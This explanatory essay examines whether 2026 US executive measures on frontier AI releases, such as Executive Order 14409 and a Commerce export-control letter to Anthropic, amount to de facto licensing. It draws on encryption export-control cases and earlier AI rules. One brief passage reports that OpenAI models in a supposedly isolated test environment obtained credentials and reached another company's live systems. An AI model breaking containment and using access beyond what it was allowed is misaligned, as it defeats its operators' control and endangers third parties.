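# Executive Restrictions on Frontier AI Releases as a Form of Licensing

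## What a licence is, and what a president can do without a new law

In 2026 the US executive branch began deciding when some of the most capable AI models could be released and who could use them. Congress had passed no law on the subject. Officials relied on an export control letter to one company, requests to others, and a review framework that the White House declined to publish. Whether these steps amount to licensing is disputed, and the dispute begins with two documents that officials issued ten days apart.

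President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. In it he invited AI developers to show powerful new models to the government before release, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times published as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to do so to ensure compliance.

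In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the June order as stopping short of formal licensing. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that no single step created a licensing regime but that together they amounted to one. The conclusions differ partly because the think tank's paper covers the order, the letter and the later requests as a whole, and partly because the answer depends on what a licence is.

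### Licences and their neighbours

A licence is official permission without which an activity is forbidden or punishable. The Federalist Society's *Ripeness, Permitting, and Public Choice* uses two common examples, selling liquor and building a house. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how US federal agencies work, defines "license" more loosely, to include registrations, memberships and any "other form of permission". That definition is too broad to help much here, since a registration and a permit can have very different effects on a release date.

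*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit more tightly, as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The agency must have discretion over the grant, its power must come from a statute, and a court must be able to review what it does. Anything with all of these elements is a permit, whatever officials call it.

Taken strictly, this definition would settle the argument about AI, because there can be no permit without a statute. But a company may need an official's approval in practice even though no law requires it, which is usually called *de facto licensing*. The definition is still useful because it separates the arrangement's effect on the company (permission, discretion and a background prohibition) from the source of the official's power (the statute) and the check on it (the court).

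Several other arrangements resemble licensing and often go by the same name.

| Arrangement | Everyday example | Does anyone need a yes first? | Going ahead regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A bar applies to sell liquor | Yes, and officials can refuse | Selling without it is an offence |
| Registration | Parents register a birth | No, the office records a fact | At most a penalty for the missing entry |
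| Notification | A family in many US states tells the school district that it will teach a child at home | No, notice is enough | At most a penalty for the missing notice |
| Voluntary testing | A household sends its well water to the county laboratory | No | Nothing |
| Recall | A regulator makes a carmaker call back cars with bad brakes | No, the cars are already on the road | A penalty for ignoring the recall |

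The line between a notice requirement and a licence is not firm. Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum from "permitted until prohibited" to "prohibited until permitted". They also describe "notice of intent" systems, in which a company tells the agency what it plans and may proceed unless the agency steps in to stop it. If the waiting period is long and the agency can easily veto the plan, such a system is well towards the strict end of the spectrum.

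Voluntary testing can also become a form of licensing if a developer that skips the test, or ignores the result, can expect to suffer for it. Under earlier agreements, the Congressional Research Service notes, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after their release. On the day the June order came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it a de facto mandatory licensing requirement in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, because he predicted that any developer acting in its own interest would take part. The order itself has no penalty for staying out.

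The June letter fits two rows of the table. Anthropic called it "recalling a commercial model", and for customers it was a recall. It was also a licence, because the model could return to foreign users only with official permission.

### Five questions

Labels, then, settle little. Five questions do better, and they can be put to a letter, a request or an act of Congress alike.

1. Must the developer get a yes before it releases the model?
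2. Can an official say no?
3. What happens if the developer releases the model anyway?
4. Does the developer know the standard?
5. Can a court, or anyone else outside the agency, review a refusal?

The answers to the first three questions show whether an arrangement works as a licence, and the last two show what kind of licence it is. For example, a liquor board that published no criteria and allowed no appeals would still be licensing bars, even if it did so arbitrarily.

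Some answers will fall between yes and no. An official who has no power to refuse a release may still be able to delay it, and for a product with a short life, a long enough delay has much the same effect as a refusal. The consequences of releasing anyway are the hardest to establish. Fines are set out in published law, but the law doesn't list the loss of a government contract, or an export control letter some weeks later, as a penalty. If every company complies, nobody finds out what would have happened to one that didn't.

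In June, Anthropic objected mainly to the standard and the procedure. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Where a president's power comes from

A US president has no general power to make law. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Most such orders are instructions to the president's own staff. A House committee wrote in 1957 that they usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", and that a president has no power over individual citizens except where the Constitution or a statute grants it (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders*).

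An order backed by a statute can bind a private company. The Defense Production Act authorises the president to make firms prioritise national defence contracts over other work, and Trump invoked it in April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to keep meat and poultry plants running. Without a statute, a president can tell agencies to test models, design a framework and invite developers to join, but the developers may decline. The June order is of this second type. It cites no particular statute, and *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a commentary on the legal site Just Security, concluded that the order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without one.

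This also removes the legal contradiction between the two June documents, though they are much harder to reconcile as policy. Trump's disclaimer covers only what one section of the order authorises, and the order's general provisions leave intact any authority that agencies already have by law. Lutnick claimed such an authority, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies as the Export Control Reform Act and the regulations under it.

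Courts use *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 US Supreme Court case, to help judge claims of presidential power. President Harry Truman, facing a steelworkers' strike during the Korean War, had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to the Court's opinion, government lawyers argued that a strike would so endanger the nation that the president had "inherent power" to act. The Court ruled against Truman by six to three. No statute or constitutional provision authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes.

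Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote separately. It is this opinion, which appears in Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that later courts have mostly followed. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

- If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum, and anyone who challenges it carries a heavy burden.
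- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where authority may be shared or uncertain. Much then depends on events, and inaction by Congress may in practice invite the president to act.
- If the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He keeps only his own constitutional powers, less whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

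Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because the government conceded that no statute authorised it, and because Congress had already set out other ways to take over property, which Truman did not use.

An AI licensing rule with no statute behind it would start in the zone of twilight, because Congress has passed nothing on the release of models. Congress's silence can come to count in a president's favour. Richards gives the example of *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.*, where the Court upheld the president's practice of reserving public land partly because Congress had left at least 252 earlier orders alone. Jackson warned in 1952 that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers". A few months of practice with AI models falls far short of the record in *Midwest Oil*, though it could grow into a similar one.

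Officials who can point to a statute are in a stronger position, but they still have to show that it covers what they did. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, as Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a step of extraordinary economic or political significance, and courts are suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law. The June letter clearly resembles such a claim, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export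 control law. But the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, so that part of the reasoning does not bind lower courts.

All of this law concerns binding orders. An official needs no statute to ask a company to delay a release, because the company is free to refuse. Whether it is free in practice again depends on what happens if it releases the model anyway.

### Weights and hosted access

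How the developer serves the model also affects what an official can control. The models at issue are *frontier models*, which the Center for American Progress defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the category changes as the technology advances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading developers in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

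Training a model produces its *weights*, a very large set of numbers. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working system, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Under *hosted access*, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay emphasizes this because it is far from clear that a company has exported a technology when the customer receives only answers.

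*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) observes that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn at any time and without notice. This is possible because one company controls access to the model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, run independently of the developer. Moonshot AI announced one of these, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July. Once other people have the files, a letter to Moonshot cannot bring them back. An official who wants to stop an open-weight model therefore has to act before the weights are published, but can still have a hosted model recalled after release, as happened in June.

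### Controlling development and controlling deployment

A government can intervene while a company is building a model or when the company offers it to others. Licensing at the second stage is more familiar. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate he supported licensing requirements with pre-deployment risk assessments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential policy paper, considered both stages and found that deployment licences are closer to what other high-risk industries have, but warned that they might not be enough because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

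In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated. The incident exposed a further gap in release licensing, since even a perfect release licence would not have prevented it. Woodward and Rogoyski use the episode to argue that rules on public release pay too little attention to how developers run their own models.

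Controls on development restrict training and research. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a scheme in which governments would cap the computing power used for training, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research, while people could still use existing models. A milder control is to require reporting, as President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI did for training above a set amount of computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways around that requirement, such as fine-tuning an existing model below the threshold or moving computation from training to use.

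Free-speech law may make research harder to control than release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and read, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. A secrecy order on research would be a classic *prior restraint*, a government order that stops speech before publication, which US courts seldom allow. No court has settled how these rules apply to AI, and the paper acknowledges that judges might treat limits on model access as prior restraints too.

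The two kinds of control overlap more in their effects. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the companies depend on investors' confidence because they borrow far more than they earn. A developer that cannot sell a finished model loses income it was counting on for the next one. Delay also costs money. The White House first planned a 90-day government review and then cut it to 30 days, and Mowshowitz remarked that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. A developer that expects to need approval also has reason to train its models to pass the officials' tests, as far as it knows what they are.

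The June letter affected development more directly. Its ban on access by foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who could no longer use the two models at work.

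## Earlier executive controls on software: encryption in the 1990s and AI from 2023 to 2025

US officials used export law to control software long before the June letter. Until 2000, an American generally needed a licence to put strong encryption code on the internet. Three people who wanted to share such code went to court, and their cases produced some of the few US rulings on whether the government can license the publication of software. The Biden administration introduced controls on AI in 2023, first with a reporting requirement and later with a licence requirement. The Trump administration dropped both in 2025.

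### Software on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and officials feared that foreign targets would use American encryption products to stop the agency from reading their messages. The Arms Export Control Act let the president list "defense articles" that nobody could export without permission. The list, which the State Department kept for him, included cryptographic software, tanks and body armour.

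The list described goods only in general terms, so unsure exporters could ask the department for a ruling. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier containing the source code for several encryption algorithms. Source code is the text that programmers write. A computer cannot run it until a program called a compiler turns it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. Officials replied within three weeks that the book was not on the munitions list. A week later Karn asked about a diskette holding the same code, and officials ruled that it was a defense article. Karn's two appeals within the department took until June 1995, and he then sued.

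In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all of Karn's claims. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the president lists as defense articles, and Richey held that the bar also covered the ruling on Karn's diskette. The bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Richey considered those and rejected them. He assumed, without deciding, that source code can be protected speech, but upheld the control because officials were targeting what the code does on a computer, not any idea in it. Karn objected that the same code was already available abroad, in the book and on the internet. Richey replied that this was a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which the court would not scrutinise.

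### The move to Commerce

In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which oversees "dual-use" goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). His two main reasons were that people increasingly used encryption for ordinary privacy and that the market for it mattered to the US economy (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

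The controls, however, stayed strict. Exporters of other goods could argue that a control was pointless because foreign firms already sold comparable products. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) barred encryption exporters from making this argument, on the ground that officials could not answer it in public or in court without revealing secrets. It also directed officials to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information it might convey. Government lawyers later relied on this distinction in court.

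The statute behind Commerce's export controls expired in 1994. Presidents kept the regulations in force under the 1977 emergency-powers law that Trump later used for tariffs, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the new rules on 30 December 1996. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau reviewed applications with other departments, including Defense and Justice, and their only criterion was whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had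 no deadline. A rejected applicant could not go to court and could only appeal within the Commerce Department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time".

"Export" was defined broadly enough to include posting code on a website, unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. It also included showing code to a foreign national inside the United States, which export lawyers call a *deemed export*. A printed book of source code was exempt, though the bureau reserved the option of controlling print that a scanner could read.

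Judged by the five questions, this was plainly a licence, with a vague standard and no court review. Going ahead without one could lead to a criminal investigation, as it did for Philip Zimmermann after he published an encryption program on the internet.

Officials also used the licence to influence what companies built. Longer keys generally make encryption stronger, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Mass-market software with a weak 40-bit key could clear a one-time review in seven days. A company that wanted to export 56-bit products had to submit a business plan and promise to build or market products with "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The bureau renewed its permission every six months if the company was meeting the plan's milestones. Congress had not required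 anyone to build key recovery, but companies made these promises because they wanted to sell abroad.

### Prior restraint and the three lawsuits

US courts treat prior restraints more strictly than punishment after publication, which at least lets the words become public and leaves a court to decide whether they broke the law. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and they are especially suspicious of licensing systems for speech, because people who depend on an official's goodwill tend to censor themselves. A city can't require a permit for a newspaper's articles, though it may require a building permit for its printing plant.

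There is a narrow exception for national security. In the 1971 case on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

A licensing system for speech can also survive if it has strict enough safeguards. The usual test comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without asking. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out what such a system needs:

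1. Any restraint before a court rules must last only for a short, specified time.
2. The courts must be able to review the decision promptly.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must carry the burden of proof there.

Judges disagree about whether the third safeguard applies to every licensing system.

Daniel Bernstein's case tested the encryption rules against these standards. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein had noticed that the government controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle to show that almost any such function could be made into an encryption system. The code filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

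Bernstein wanted to publish the code, a paper about the method and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him all three needed a licence. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* traces the case over the next eight years. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. That December she held that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in August 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them. She suspended her order against enforcement while the government appealed.

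In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and thought it obvious that requiring a licence to publish equations would raise a free-speech problem. The rules failed the first two *Freedman* safeguards because a referral to the president could last indefinitely and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher also cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had good reason not to voice their complaints, because they were at the regulators' mercy.

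The ruling was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software is not expressive, and she took no position on object code. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate harm to national security, so the panel did not have to decide whether an exception for such harm applied.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was primarily a tool, not a text as the majority had treated it. He reasoned that most people want the code to encrypt things and very few want to discuss it, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. Nelson would have rejected Bernstein's challenge to the rules as a whole, but would have let him challenge their application to his own academic work.

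On 30 September 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger group of judges. It withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor, which is therefore not binding precedent. Commerce relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to his website, cr.yp.to, a government lawyer said at a hearing in October 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of them, such as a requirement that researchers at conferences send an email every time they changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

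Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. A district judge ruled against him, finding that encryption code is mostly functional and therefore not protected by the First Amendment.

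In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that source code is protected speech even though it also performs a function. However, courts still consider that function when weighing the government's reasons for controlling the code, and national security can outweigh the speaker's interest. The government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The court did not decide whether the government had done so, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the relaxed rules. The Junger opinion remains in force, unlike the Bernstein opinion.

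Karn's appeal ended similarly. After Clinton moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit returned *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) to the lower court without deciding the constitutional questions. In all three appeals, the government changed the rules before the courts had finally settled whether the old ones were lawful, and none of the cases reached the Supreme Court.

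### Why the controls loosened

The government announced a new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after the panel's ruling for Bernstein. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect the following January. Anyone could publish open-source encryption code online after emailing the bureau a copy or the web address. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, usually after a one-time technical review. A company could go ahead if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete request. Most sales to foreign governments still required a licence, and tight restrictions remained on seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, encryption for private customers had moved most of the way from "prohibited until permitted" to "permitted until prohibited".

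Commercial reasons seem to have contributed more to the new encryption rules than the lawsuits did, though the lawsuits probably added some pressure. According to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), the government had already relaxed the rules for banking, health care and online commerce a year earlier, before the panel ruled. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) attribute the new rules to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, and report that the industry saw the rules as a victory.

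Companies also feared that the European Union would let its firms export freely, and the Commerce Department promised to protect US exporters if that happened. Members of Congress had introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption bill, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists among proposals that would have forced the government to loosen its controls.

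### Reporting large training runs

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied partly on the Defense Production Act. Trump had used the Act to keep meat plants open. It also allows the government to demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, and Biden used that power to require reports from developers of the largest AI models.

The order set temporary thresholds, measured in arithmetic operations:

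- a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations
- a computing cluster in one data centre that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with fast enough links between its machines

A cluster of that size, running constantly at full speed, would reach the general threshold for a model in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Actual training runs are less efficient, so they take longer.

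Developers of models above a set threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the developers' reports every quarter, but never finalized it.

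The duty to report was binding, because wilfully refusing a demand for information under the Act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the order gave no official the power to refuse a release, so a developer that reported alarming test results could release the model the next day. The order therefore created a notification system, and a fairly weak one, because it set no waiting period during which officials could object.

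Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No court had ruled on whether a statute about industrial capacity could authorize it.

### A licence for model weights

In the last week of Biden's term, Commerce published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it limited exports of advanced AI chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order.

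Here, by contrast, a developer above the figure needed a licence to send the weights abroad, which officials could refuse. There were exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. A company that wilfully exported the weights without a licence would face criminal penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. This was therefore a true licence requirement, but only for exporting the weights. A developer needed no permission to train a model or to sell access to it within the United States.

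The 2025 rule exempted model weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. In 1996, by contrast, putting encryption code on the internet counted as an export and required a licence.

No company ever had to apply, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before developers were to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Commerce said the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation.

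### What carries over to hosted models

Karn, Bernstein and Junger all wanted to distribute code. A developer that offers a hosted model keeps its code and sends out answers, so the protection for source code in *Junger* doesn't directly help it. It would have to argue that the answers are speech, or that cutting off the model interferes with its users' speech. The encryption cases addressed neither argument. Model weights are also hard to fit under *Junger*'s protection, since they resemble object code more than source code. Nelson's dissent may also be more persuasive for AI than it was for Snuffle, because hardly any customers want to read a model.

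If a court nevertheless treated access to a model as protected speech, the *Freedman* safeguards would matter, and a ban with no time limit and no judicial review would have the same defects the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules. If the court did not treat access as protected speech, the developer would be closer to Karn's position, and judges might be just as reluctant to question a national security decision.

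The relaxed encryption rules partly covered online services. Internet providers abroad could use American encryption to serve the general public without a licence, but needed one for services specific to a government. Even then, the control applied to a product that had left the United States. The same rules let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without review, an exemption that Anthropic's foreign employees did not have in June 2026.

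The AI Diffusion Rule regulated the export of model weights. A customer in Paris who sends a prompt to a server in Virginia receives no weights, so ordinary use of a hosted model did not need a licence under the rule. The main legal dispute over the 2026 letter is whether export control law can cover such use in another way.

Reporting rules avoid this difficulty. Biden's order applied to the training run, whether the developer later published the weights, sold access or kept the model to itself. Officials could have learned about a dangerous model before anyone outside the company used it, but they would have needed another power to stop its release.

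## Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary review before release

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 followed Anthropic's 7 April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

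Anthropic gave a limited group access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. The group included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and patch flaws before other developers had models with similar capabilities. It had been discussing the model with US officials, but presented the limits on access as its own decision.

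### Officials and wider access to Mythos

The government wanted to use Mythos as well as contain it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House on 17 April, while the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The NSA was already among the roughly 50 organisations with access.

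Less than two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the officials' reasons as security and computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, was among those who believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. "Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that talks with the government about admitting more organisations were collaborative.

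The objection did not last. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, twice the number officials had opposed adding in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the expansion to several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government, but does not mention official approval of the new list. The episode is therefore weak evidence of a licence. Officials may have held up the expansion for about a month, or Anthropic may have needed that time anyway.

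### From 90 days to 30

By early May, officials were considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before release. Some wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The administration then backed away from compulsory review, and by the third week of May it had a draft that asked developers to submit certain models voluntarily, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*.

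The main dispute with industry was over how long the government could have a model for review. *White House postpones executive order on AI*, by Gold and Holmes, reported that the draft allowed up to 90 days and that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. Other countries also run their own safety tests, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported uncertainty about whether a company could share a model with allied governments while US officials were reviewing it.

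Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry among some in the industry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

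The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also lobbied against the order. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk and Meta each denied this, saying that the conversation with Trump took place only after he had decided not to sign.

Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a news report reposted by the University of Georgia. He approved a revised version on 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

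Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the May draft in full. The only substantive change in the signed order was from 90 days to 30. The disclaimer about licensing is identical in both, so Sacks and the people he spoke for had objected to an order that already disclaimed licensing, presumably because they doubted that the disclaimer would hold.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that participating developers would release their models later than those that did not take part, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. But they argued that without an order, officials would still seek access to these models, through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

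### What Section 3 provides

The review is in Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a test for identifying the models of interest and a framework through which developers could submit them. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

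Section 3(a) requires officials to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category.

The secrecy is a large change from Biden's 2023 order, which let developers work out from their own records whether a training run had passed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under Trump's order, developers cannot know the threshold unless officials tell them, which officials may do "as appropriate".

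The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves some doubt about what is being determined. "Such a determination" comes straight after a phrase about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the NSA only decides where the threshold is. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary, takes it to mean that the agency has the final say over which models are above the threshold. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it the same way and objects that one agency both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision.

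Under the framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the company's secrets. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The 30 days in the order run "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is itself one of the trusted partners, and the first to see the model. News reports often get this period wrong. Fortune (2026) described a review of up to a month before public release, as did a law firm's guide by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* also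 places the review before public release but gives no length.

Suppose a developer gives officials a model on 1 September and plans to give it to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October. The review would end on 1 October, but the public might get the model the next day, a year later or never, because the order has no timetable for general release. For example, many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, so a 30-day review would have ended by about March, even though Anthropic had no plans for a public release.

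The order is also unclear about how to time the review when a developer skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public. Officials would presumably count back from the release date, but the order does not specify this. It also does not require the developer to wait for the results or provide for an extension if 30 days are too few.

The choice of partners could matter as much as the timing. Anthropic picked the first Glasswing members itself, and officials objected only when it wanted to add more. Under Section 3(b), officials can take part in the selection from the start. No published criteria define a trusted partner, and no rule settles disagreements between the company and the government. A bank with early access can patch its systems before attackers have a comparable model, while a competitor without access has to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that this lets officials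 favour some companies over others. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

### How much the disclaimer rules out

Several commentators read Section 3(c) as a ban on licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein described the May draft as "explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime". Cooper, Cease and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, said that the order "explicitly prohibits" mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the clause "slams the door" on an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they go on sale.

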